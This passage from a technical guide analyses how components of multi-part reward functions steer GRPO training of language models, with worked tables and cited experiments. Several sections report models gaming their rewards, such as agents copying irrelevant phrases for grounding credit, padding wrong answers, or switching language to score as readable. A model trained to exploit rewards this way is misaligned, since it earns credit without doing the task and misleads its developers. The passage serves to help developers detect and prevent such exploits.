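Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect of scale with an example of four answers and three rewards. Rewards 1 and 2 vary little and have a correlation of 0.98. Reward 3 varies much more and has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of the other two.

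| | Variance | Covariances with the other two | Covariance with the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0.1749 | 0.1707 and 0.1728 | 0.5184 | 3.3% |
| Reward 2 | 0.1749 | 0.1707 and 0.1728 | 0.5184 | 3.3% |
| Reward 3 | 14.1696 | 0.1728 and 0.1728 | 14.5152 | 93.3% |
| Total | | | 15.5520 | 100% |

Reward 3's variance alone makes up 91.1% of the total variance, and its covariances with rewards 1 and 2 raise its share to 93.3%. Its correlations with them are much weaker than the correlation between rewards 1 and 2, but its covariances are slightly larger because covariance grows with the scale of the rewards.

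A component's scale can determine whether it is minor or dominant. In another of their examples, rewards 1 and 2 each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and reward 3 has a correlation of 0.1 with both. Reward 3's share is 23% if its standard deviation is also 1, but 84% if its standard deviation is 5.

Other definitions of a component's contribution give different numbers. Reward 3 in the table above has a share of 93.3%, but its variance alone is 91.1% of the total, and removing it would lower the total variance by 95.6%. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, studied the same problem for exams made up of several subtests and showed that a component's unique contribution to the total variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. The three figures here are close enough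 that the choice of definition doesn't matter. When they differ widely, the developer should look at the covariances themselves.

The coding reward's components are strongly correlated by design, since a program must compile to run and run to pass. If a group contains three passing programs and one with a syntax error, the syntax, compilation, running and passing components all separate the three from the fourth. Their shares are in the ratio of their weights, so syntax gets a twelfth of the share that passing gets, even though the syntax error caused the program to lose credit for all four. A component's share counts only the points that component contributed to the ranking, so it can understate how many points the program lost because of the underlying fault.

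### A safe gap with the wrong component in control

The coding reward gives every passing program at least 0.25 more than any failing one. Suppose the model writes four programs for a problem, and all four have the right format and run but fail the tests. Each earns 0.40 for format, syntax, compilation and running. Their similarity scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Similarity | Points from similarity | Total reward | Advantage |
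|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.46 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.34 |

Only similarity varies, so its share is 100%. The positive gap has no effect because the group contains no correct program. Reducing the similarity weight from 0.30 to 0.03 would widen the gap but leave these four advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

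The same reward function behaves differently in other groups. The next table keeps the four similarity scores the same and changes only which programs run, pass or save time.

| Group | Running | Passing | Similarity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four run and fail | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two run and fail (similarity 0.2 and 0.6), two crash | 94% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The two most similar pass, the others run and fail | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |
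| The two least similar pass, the others run and fail | 0% | 123% | −23% | 0% |
| All four pass, and the least similar takes half the reference time | 0% | 0% | 120% | −20% |

Since similarity's share ranges from −23% to 120%, no single figure describes its influence. The developer should calculate the shares for each group, then report them separately for groups with no correct answers, some correct answers, and only correct answers. A large share for similarity may be acceptable when every program passes, because the model is choosing between correct solutions. When no program passes, similarity serves as a measure of progress, and the developer has to decide whether it measures progress well.

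Similarity's share also depends on how the groups are combined. If a sample contains one group like the first row and one like the third, the average of their shares is 59%. Pooling the groups, by summing their covariances and variances before dividing, gives 20%, because the group with two passing programs has 29 times the variance. The average is the right figure for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives every group with any variation the same total of squared advantages. The pooled figure suits Dr. GRPO, where groups with larger differences in reward have larger updates.

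For the models in *CorrGRPO*, groups without a passing program were probably common. Before training, 1.75% of the smallest model's programs and 14.91% of the largest model's passed on the test problems. If every problem were equally hard, 87% of the smallest model's groups of eight and 27% of the largest model's would contain no passing program. Because some problems are harder than others, the true figures would be higher.

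Similarity wouldn't have decided all of these groups. Only 61% of the smallest model's programs ran without an error, so most of its groups would also have varied in whether programs ran. Ordinary GRPO training raised that figure to 88%, while the fraction that passed rose only to 3.07%. As a result, groups in which every program runs and none passes probably became more common, which would have given similarity more influence even though the reward weights stayed the same. Hu and colleagues don't report the shares of these groups, so this is a calculation from average rates.

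### Negative shares and constant components

A component has a negative share in a group when answers that scored higher on it tended to have lower totals. The other shares then add up to more than 100%. When the two least similar programs pass, the 0.60 for passing easily outweighs the points for similarity, so the ranking is correct and the negative share is harmless. A brevity component can have a negative share for the same reason if the correct answers are longer.

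The −20% for speed is more troubling. In that group, all four programs pass, and one earns 0.10 for taking half the reference program's time. But that program is also the least similar to the reference, and its total is slightly below the mean, which gives it an advantage of −0.35. The update from this group therefore makes a correct and fast program less likely, although the designers added the speed component to encourage such programs. One group like this is no cause for concern, but if speed has a negative share in most groups where it varies, the component isn't working as intended.

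A positive share means the same for a penalty as for a score, because $X_k$ includes the minus sign. It shows that answers with smaller penalties tended to have higher totals.

Shares can become very large when components nearly cancel. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 0.9 and a correlation of −0.95, their shares are about 145% and −45%, and a slightly different sample could change both considerably. A few such groups can distort an average, so it helps to also report the median and the components' standard deviations. The alternative definitions also give different results in the group where the two least similar programs pass. Similarity's variance alone is 8% of the total variance, its share is −23%, and removing it would raise the total variance by 54%.

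A component that is constant within a group has a share of zero. This can mean that every answer satisfied it or that none did, so the developer should record the component's mean along with its share. If every component is constant, the total has no variance and the shares are undefined. The code should count such groups separately instead of recording a zero for every component. It should also ignore variances small enough to be rounding error, since dividing by them can produce a large share for a component that didn't really vary.

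A component that gives every rollout the same score has no influence, whatever its weight. Rangapur and colleagues point out that if every rollout gets a page's chart wrong in the same way, there is no signal to reweight. The developer would need different prompts, a better starting model or a component with finer partial credit.

The formula assumes that the total is a sum of the components. If a gate applies to only one component, the gated score can serve as $R_k$. If a factor multiplies the whole sum, as the language factor in *CantoneseLLM v2* does, multiplying each component by that factor gives parts that still add up to the total. But each component's share then includes differences caused by the factor. Comparing the shares with and without the factor shows how much of the ranking depends on language.

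### What happened when one component dominated

Ichihara and colleagues first tested their theory on a simulated choice between 50 options, called arms, each with a hidden quality drawn at random. Rewards 1 and 3 are the arm's quality plus noise, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 for the noise. Reward 2 has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and subtracts a tenth of reward 1, which makes the two negatively correlated. Training lasts 5,000 steps, with eight arms sampled at each step. Over five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved rewards 2 and 3 slowly or not at all. A version that divides each component by its own within-group standard deviation before adding them improved all three.

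For arms chosen at random, the shares in this experiment are about 103%, −6% and 3%. All three rewards are highest, on average, for the same arm, so GRPO had no conflict between objectives to resolve. It learned slowly because about nine tenths of the variance in the total was noise, nearly all of it from reward 1. A component can therefore have a large share just because it is noisy, such as a judge that gives different scores to the same answer. Scoring the same answers several times would reveal the noise.

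The translation experiments involve a real conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with two components of equal weight. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, compares the output with a reference translation, and jReadability estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's translations with the starting model's, taking both accuracy and readability into account. A preference rate of 50% means no difference. The results for ordinary GRPO were:

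| Model | BLEURT, before and after | jReadability, before and after | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.69 | Not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.89, 0.92 | Not reported |

The Llama-3.2 model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, a simple English paraphrase of the English source, scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

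One could have predicted this from the spread of the scores. On a standard set of test texts, the standard deviation of Llama-3.2's scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.23 for readability and from 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT, depending on the type of text. If the two were uncorrelated, readability's share would be 85 to 92%, despite the equal weights. These standard deviations measure spread across translations of different texts, so they are only a rough substitute for the spread within groups. During training of the Sarashina model, however, readability consistently varied more than BLEURT.

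The harm from readability's large share varied between models. GPT-4o-mini ranked the trained Sarashina model above its starting model, even though BLEURT had fallen. Qwen2.5-7B gained readability with no loss on BLEURT. For Llama-3.2, the readability component was also faulty, because it gave high scores to text in the wrong language.

That fault had a large effect in translation into Chinese, where GRPO with a different readability score raised Llama-3.2's rate of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty to the readability score for any non-Chinese output, the rate fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2% without the penalty. Dividing each component by its own standard deviation, with no penalty, lowered the rate of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6% and raised the preference rate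 to 71.7%. Either correcting the readability score or reducing its influence would therefore have prevented most of the harm. Scoring a constructed answer in the wrong language would have exposed the fault before training.

Dr. GRPO did less damage than GRPO on the Japanese task with the Sarashina model, leaving BLEURT at 0.67 and readability at 0.73, although the components have the same shares within any given group under both methods. Shares show the direction in which each component pushes the model but not how far the model will move, so the difference may be due to the size of the updates. Japanese readability had a standard deviation of around 0.2, so omitting the division by the reward's standard deviation made the advantages much smaller relative to the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. The Chinese readability score had a standard deviation of about 1 or more,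 and with it Dr. GRPO produced 70.7% non-Chinese outputs.

Equal shares are not always desirable either. In an instruction-following experiment, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a component that rewards answers close to the reference length. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. When each component was normalised separately, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. They regard this as the correct result when two objectives conflict and both matter, but a designer who cared mainly about answer quality would consider the run a failure. Whether a component counts as dominant depends on the shares its designers intended, so they need to decide roughly what those are before measuring them.

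In one training run of OCRia-1, the formatting component became the largest contributor to the ranking within ten steps, while the table component's contribution fell by half. The model's scores on tables then got worse. Rangapur and colleagues explain that a component with a small weight can dominate if it varies a lot within groups. Their content component barely varied, so it rarely decided the ranking. They describe a single run and give no figures for the contributions, so it isn't certain that the change in influence caused the loss on tables. Still, a component's influence can grow quickly as the model learns, which is a reason to keep measuring it after training starts.

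Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured which reward component dominated the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One component rewarded an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same problem and included a small bonus for format. The other rewarded self-certainty, which is high when the model gives most of the probability to a few possible next tokens. Both components had a weight of 0.5.

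To separate the two influences, Joarder and colleagues split the training loss into one part for each component. They calculated the gradient of each part with respect to every token's log-probability, without continuing back through the network. Both gradients would pass through the same network, so they argue that the ratio between them should be roughly preserved in the changes to the model's parameters. When they added the components before normalising, the self-certainty gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement gradient throughout training.

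The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems peaked at 69.4% and had fallen to 46.5% by step 280. With each component normalised separately and everything else unchanged, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. Self-certainty was a particularly bad component to have driving the update. When the same model was trained on self-certainty alone, its accuracy reached 72.9% by step 40 but was zero from step 200 onwards, because the model had learned to write short, confident templates that never gave an answer.

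A developer can find an imbalance this large without calculating gradients. Joarder and colleagues trace the ratio to the standard deviations of the two components before normalisation. If the components are uncorrelated and one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, it accounts for 99% of the variance in their sum. Scores from a few dozen groups of the starting model's answers would be enough to reveal a difference of that size.

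## Components that take over because they are easy to earn

A component's share describes its influence at one moment. A component with a small weight and a modest share on the starting model can still take over, because the model learns to earn it before learning to answer correctly.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for which components improve during training. They start with one prompt and one small training step. The step multiplies the probability $\pi(y)$ of each answer $y$ by $e^{\eta R(y)}$, where $R(y)$ is its total reward and $\eta$ the step size, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When $\eta$ is small, the new probability is approximately

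$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[1 + \eta\,(R(y) - \bar{R})\bigr],$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean total reward. Multiplying this by the answer's score on component $k$ and summing over all answers gives the change in that component's mean score:

$$\text{change in the mean of } R_k \;\approx\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_k, R).$$

A component therefore improves if answers that score higher on it also tend to have higher totals, and gets worse if they tend to have lower totals. The share includes this covariance between component and total, so a rewarded component whose share is negative in most groups will probably get worse.

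The rule also applies to traits that no component rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a version of it that evolutionary biologists call the Price equation. In a small simulation with a fixed list of answers, the change in a trait's average at each step exactly equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which training multiplied each answer's probability.

For a correctness component $C$ that returns 1 or 0, the covariance has a simple form. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct,

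$$\mathrm{Cov}(C, R) = p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar{R}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{R}_{\text{other}}\bigr),$$

where the last two terms are the mean totals of correct answers and of all others. A positive gap makes the difference positive, so the law predicts that correctness will improve. But the improvement is slow when $p$ is close to zero.

Suppose 2% of answers are correct, half follow the required format, and the two are unrelated. Correctness has a weight of 1 and format has a weight of 0.2. Format then accounts for only 34% of the variance in the total reward, but its success rate initially rises about 2.5 times as fast as the correctness rate (0.05 against 0.02, in units of $\eta$).

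The formula probably understates the difference because it treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Following a format or stopping early is the same behavior on every prompt, so an update on one prompt also helps on the others, whereas each problem needs its own answer.

The covariances change as the model changes. Lu and Jiang point out that a component can therefore improve early in training and get worse later. For a weighted sum of components $R_j$ with weights $w_j$, the covariance between correctness $C$ and the total is $\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(C, R_j)$. If an easy component is negatively correlated with correctness, giving it enough weight makes the whole sum negative.

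Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B on the Math500 problems. The reward gave nearly equal weight to three yes-or-no components: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared a plain weighted sum with six established ways of combining objectives. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, training with the weighted sum quickly produced high conciseness and clarity scores but sacrificed accuracy, while some methods that kept accuracy high did poorly on the other two. With Qwen3-1.7B, the same methods could improve all three. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward function alone whether an easy component will take over.

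The gradients of the three components mostly didn't point in opposite directions, so a test for conflicting gradients wouldn't have revealed the problem. Checking the weights would have, because conciseness and clarity together count for twice as much as accuracy. A short, clear, wrong answer earns about 0.67, while a long, unclear, correct one earns about 0.33. The experiments cover only small models and one set of problems, but they show that the failure can occur with several ways of combining the components.

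### A length reward that filled up first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. This happened with both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each component separately. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

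The lasting loss was mainly on the hardest problems. On the AIME competition, accuracy after GRPO training was 23.1%, down from 29.8%. On four other benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +5.1 percentage points. Before training, 91.5% of the model's AIME answers were longer than 4,000 tokens, so some may have needed the extra length.

Length was the easier component because the model could improve its score on every problem by writing less. The model's starting success rates would not have shown this, since only 8.5% of its AIME answers were within the length limit, while 29.8% were correct.

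Liu and colleagues then tried to make length less important by lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 when training the 7-billion-parameter version, while keeping the correctness weight at 1. At a length weight of 1.0, GRPO cut the rate of overlong AIME answers from 85.6% to 2.1%. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the rate by only 0.4 and 0.2 points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the number of overlong answers.

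Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two components. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed, because it cancels the length weight in any group where only length varies, such as when all 16 answers to a problem are wrong.

Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 also widened the reward gap between a long correct answer and a short wrong one from 0 to 0.5. The wider gap had almost no effect on how often the model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues had more success with a length reward that only correct answers could earn.

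The covariance law doesn't fully explain the early fall in correctness. Even at equal weights, no wrong answer scored higher than a correct one, so the law predicts that correctness should not fall on any single problem under GRPO. Correctness probably fell because the model learned to stop early from groups in which only length varied, and carried that habit over to problems that needed more working.

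### A search agent that looked better as it got worse

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward summed five components. One measured how closely the words of the answer matched the reference, and another rewarded "grounding", the use of words from the retrieved passages. The other three penalized making many searches, repeating queries and writing invalid tool calls. The model could therefore give a wrong answer and still earn the grounding reward and avoid every penalty, for example by searching once and copying an irrelevant phrase from the results.

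At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on an average of about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to around 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Its grounding score was about 88%, and it made roughly one search per question. Around step 1,302, training collapsed into very long, truncated outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

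Verma blames the structure of the reward, because four of the five components could be earned regardless of correctness. The second collapse suggests that the length limit wasn't the main cause. But these are one practitioner's runs, and a version trained only on word overlap with the reference also collapsed, after about 600 steps and with excessive searching. When Verma later repeated the plain sum in a comparison of reward designs, the run did not collapse, although it did worse than a design that gated the behaviour components on correctness. The runs are better evidence that training reward and accuracy can diverge than that the four extra components caused the collapse.

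The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, and some scores dropped by 7 to 11 points when Verma repeated the evaluations with 500.

### Rewarding format, length or visible steps

The small testbed that compared answer extractors also included a run that rewarded only format. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct earned 1 for putting an answer, right or wrong, between the required tags and 0 otherwise. Of the two other runs, one rewarded only accuracy and the other rewarded a mixture of accuracy and format. In this table, accuracy is the fraction of replies whose last number is correct.

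| Reward | Format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438, 1.000 | 0.228, 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390, 0.062 | 0.258, 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy and 0.3 format | 0.390, 0.838 | 0.258, 0.325 |

Most of the accuracy loss in the format-only run happened in the first 20 steps, by which time format had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. With the mixed reward, accuracy dipped to 0.223 at step 20 and then rose, so an easy component doesn't always displace a harder one. Each reward was tested in only one run, with 100 training problems and 50 test problems.

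The extractor comparison allows a rough check of whether the covariance law could have predicted the fall in accuracy. Of 500 answers from the starting model, 140 were correct, and the strict extractor found 44 of those between the tags. If about 40% of the answers used the tags, roughly 22% of the tagged answers were correct, compared with 32% of the others. Format and correctness were therefore negatively correlated, so the law predicts a fall. But if training had only made the existing tagged answers more common, accuracy would have stopped falling at about 22%. It fell to 2.5%, so the model must also have changed what it wrote inside the tags.

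A format reward can also be fairly harmless. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that writes programs by repeatedly refining a whole draft. In one run, the format reward quickly approached 1, while the reward for passing tests stayed near zero. Trained on the format reward alone, the model solved 65.2% of HumanEval problems and 14.0% of problems in the harder LiveCodeBench. With the test-based reward, it solved 53.9% and 14.9%. One likely reason for the limited damage is that a component stops affecting the update once every answer satisfies it.

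In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with three different reward functions, using five runs for each. Rewarding only accuracy and format led to 48.4% correct answers. Adding components for length and for avoiding repetition lowered this to 22.8%, and then adding one for phrases such as "Step 1" led to 29.9%. Training collapsed in three of the five runs with the length and repetition components, and Pradipta found that the model had learned to write long responses with little content.

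The length component had a weight of only 0.1, but it penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, so padding a wrong answer up to the length cap could add as much as 0.08 to its total. In a group of six wrong answers, only length and repetition could make the rewards differ. Checking the gap between correct and wrong answers would not have revealed this problem, because the gap was large. Among answers in the right format, the lowest total for a correct answer was 0.93 and the highest for a wrong one was 0.09.

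The thesis is only moderately good evidence about length, because its designs also differed in how much weight they gave format. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. With the largest reward, nearly all answers contained step markers, and about half of the answers with markers were correct, but overall accuracy was 29.9%.

### Success rates and correlations

To look for these risks, a developer can take labelled groups of answers from the starting model and first measure how often answers satisfy each component and in how many groups its score varies. A component that varies in far more groups than correctness will account for most of the early updates.

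The length experiment shows that a low starting rate doesn't make a component safe. The developer should also ask whether one habit would raise the score on every prompt. Stopping early, adding tags or writing "Step 1" would do so, whereas passing a program's tests requires a different solution to each problem.

The second measurement is the correlation between each component and correctness. For each prompt that has both correct and other answers, the developer subtracts the component's mean score among the others from its mean among the correct ones. If this difference is $d_k$, the difference in total reward is

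$$\bar{R}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{R}_{\text{other}} = w_C + \sum_k w_k d_k.$$

If correct answers are within the length limit 30 percentage points less often than wrong ones, a length component with a weight of 0.5 reduces the average reward advantage of correct answers by 0.15. The developer should compare correct and wrong answers to the same prompt. Easy problems tend to have short, correct answers, so pooling all problems can make brevity look helpful when it isn't.

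A positive correlation at the start of training may not last. If the length limit during training cuts off long answers, those answers count as wrong, so shorter answers look better. Once few answers reach the limit, shortening them further may only remove useful reasoning.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether such covariances can predict the results of training. They changed how much a reward model valued features such as headers and lists. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of six starting models and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. Adding a component is the same kind of edit, and it changes the reward by $w_k R_k$.

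The experiment compared 200-step runs using edited reward models with runs using an unedited copy. The covariances predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign for every starting model, and explained 82% of the standardised change. But this analysis excluded two of the eight edits because response length had grown out of control, with 48% of responses reaching the limit under one edit and 30% under the other. The result therefore provides little evidence about cases in which one feature takes over completely.

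Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for less time. Wang and colleagues also predicted how far the reward model's scores would exceed those of stronger judges. Their ranking of the edits was accurate for the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200. Their ranking of three real upgrades to the reward model held. A developer who relies on covariances should measure them again on later versions of the model.

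### Reward for ignoring the task

The third measurement is how much reward an answer can get without attempting the task. The developer writes one template answer, scores it on many prompts, and compares its total reward with the starting model's mean. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's mean, so a template can become more common during training even if every correct answer scores higher.

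In the coding reward, a function that returns its input unchanged earns 0.40, plus some reward for similarity. Before training, 61% of the smallest model's programs ran and 1.75% passed the tests, which added about 0.15 and 0.01 to its average reward. If the model always wrote the function that returns its input, it would earn 0.25 for running and lose the 0.01 for passing. It would also lose any reward for speed, but its expected total would still be higher than before unless its similarity score fell by more than about 0.28.

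The template should look like something a model could drift towards. For a format component, it could be a number between the right tags, and for a search agent, a phrase copied from the first result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested its draft reward on constructed answers and found three exploits before training, including fluent reasoning that contained no computation.

The developer can also calculate what share of the total reward goes to wrong answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, measured this share during a run that taught Qwen3-4B to reason in the language of the question. Their reward was 0.7 for a correct answer plus up to 0.3 for using the right language. Wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward, and nearly all the text in those that earned any reward was in the right language.

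A similar figure can be estimated before training. If a fraction $p$ of answers are correct and all of them use the right language, wrong answers receive

$$\frac{0.3\,(1-p)}{0.3 + 0.7p}$$

of the reward. That is 47% when a quarter of the answers are correct and 73% when a tenth are. The figure can exaggerate the danger under GRPO, because language credit that every answer in a group receives cancels out. It is more worrying if the amount varies between wrong answers, since the model can then raise its reward without solving more problems.

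Removing the component may not fix the problem. Li and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correctness alone. In the five languages other than English, it used the requested language in only 8.7% of its answers, down from 99.4% before reinforcement learning. They trained each version only once, but the difference is very large. The developers needed the language reward, but had to withhold it from wrong answers.

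## Changing how the components are combined

Developers can repair a reward function by changing how its components are combined. They can withhold a component from wrong answers, normalise each component before adding, divide the total by a different number, or adjust the weights during training. None of these repairs corrects a component that returns the wrong value, so developers should fix such components first. Each repair also changes the totals or the advantages, so it can invalidate the result of an earlier check, such as a positive gap.

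### Normalising each component before adding

GRPO adds the components and then normalises the total. GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each component first:

$$z_{k,i} = \frac{R_{k,i} - \bar{R}_k}{s_k}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{Z_i - \bar{Z}}{s_Z}.$$

Here $R_{k,i}$ is the score of rollout $i$ on component $k$, and $\bar{R}_k$ and $s_k$ are that component's mean and standard deviation within the group. The last step uses the mean $\bar{Z}$ and standard deviation $s_Z$ of the whole batch. Since each component's normalised scores add up to zero in every group, $\bar{Z}$ is zero, and the last step only divides all the advantages by $s_Z$. This stops them from growing as designers add components. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

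Liu and colleagues explain the purpose with a group of two rollouts and two components that each return 0 or 1. The table gives the second rollout's advantage, and the first rollout's is its negative. The standard deviations use $n-1$, and the GDPO column leaves out the batch step.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
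| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

GRPO gives an answer that is better on both components the same advantage as an answer that is better on only one, while GDPO gives it twice as much.

GDPO can also separate rollouts with equal totals, though not in Liu and colleagues' example. In their group of three, two rollouts earn only the first component and the third earns only the second. Because each rollout earns exactly one of the two components, the normalised scores cancel when the weights are equal, and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO. If instead there are four rollouts and three components, and two rollouts earn only the first component, one earns only the second and one earns only the third, all the totals are still 1. But GDPO gives the first two rollouts advantages of −0.15 and the others 0.15, because a point counts for more when fewer rollouts earn it.

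Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for graded scores in *BalCapRL*. Under GRPO, with the other rollouts fixed, an answer's component scores affect its advantage only through their total. They consider this a defect and use GDPO to train image-captioning models. But a designer who chooses weights carefully may want answers with equal totals to count equally. Under GDPO, the trade-off rate between components changes from group to group, depending on how much each component's scores vary within the group.

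### How normalising can reverse a ranking

A positive gap guarantees the order of the advantages under GRPO but not under GDPO. For example, four programs scored by the coding reward might all run and save no time, while the two least similar to the reference pass the tests and the other two fail. Only the passing and similarity components then vary.

| Similarity | Result | GRPO | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, weights of 0.60 and 0.30 |
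|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Passes | 0.87 | −0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | Passes | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | Fails | −1.12 | −0.55 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 | Fails | −0.87 | 0.34 | −0.20 |

With equal weights, training makes a failing program more likely and a passing one less likely, even though the passing program has the higher total reward (1.06 versus 0.64). The configured weights restore the right order here if the code applies them after normalising. If the code instead multiplies similarity by 0.30 before dividing by the standard deviation, the 0.30 cancels and the results match the equal-weight column.

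If two components return 0 or 1 and each is standardized within the group before they are added, a developer can calculate how large the correctness weight has to be. If four of eight answers are correct and one of those four has the wrong format, the correct answers are two standard deviations above the wrong ones on the correctness component, and the misformatted answer is about three standard deviations below the others on the format component. The misformatted answer then scores above the wrong answers only if the correctness weight is more than about 1.5 times the format weight. In a group of 16, again with half the answers correct and one misformatted, the factor is about 2.1. In a plain sum, the correctness weight only has to be larger than the format weight.

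Normalising also enlarges meaningless differences. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass and timing noise gives them speed scores between 0 and 0.02. In the plain sum, the noise can change a total by at most 0.004. After normalisation, the speed scores have the same standard deviation as the similarity scores, so noise determines much of the ranking.

### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to name the right function and supply its parameters. The reward was the sum of a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

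| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is therefore not a substitute for GDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to instability, but the two components' different scales may be enough to explain it. If half of a group has the right format and nothing else varies, the undivided advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, while correctness can separate two answers by up to 6. GRPO's division enlarges the format differences in such groups, and GDPO puts both components on the same scale in every group.

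In the experiment with the 4,000-token limit, accuracy fell less with GDPO than with GRPO, but it still fell. On the AIME competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after GDPO, just below its starting score and 6.3 points above its score after GRPO. Two larger models started at 55.4% and 63.7%. They scored 50.2% and 54.6% after GRPO, and 53.1% and 56.9% after GDPO.

An outside comparison found more mixed results for GDPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with a plain sum of the components, their product, and an equally weighted GDPO. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, the rate of correct format was 93.8% with GDPO and 64.4% with the plain sum. Accuracy was also higher with GDPO, at 36.4% versus 27.8% by one scoring method and 52.1% versus 51.3% by another. On science questions, GDPO's overall score, which combines format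 and accuracy, was 3.5 points higher than the plain sum's for one model, 0.1 higher for a second and 0.7 lower for a third.

Liang and colleagues also trained with correctness alone, then added format, then length. As components were added, correctness clearly fell with GDPO but stayed roughly stable with the plain sum, which learned format and length less well. Equal weights make the drop under GDPO likely. If the normalised components are uncorrelated and all vary, correctness contributes all the variance of their sum when it is alone, half when format is added, and a third when length is added too.

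Their own method trains one network with a separate learned prefix for each component and another for failures, then combines the resulting predictions at every token instead of adding the rewards. On the same tool-calling task, it reached 95.2% correct format and accuracies of 36.2% and 53.5%, close to GDPO. Its memory and computation grow with the number of components, which would be a serious problem for a reward with dozens of them.

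### Penalties that are usually zero

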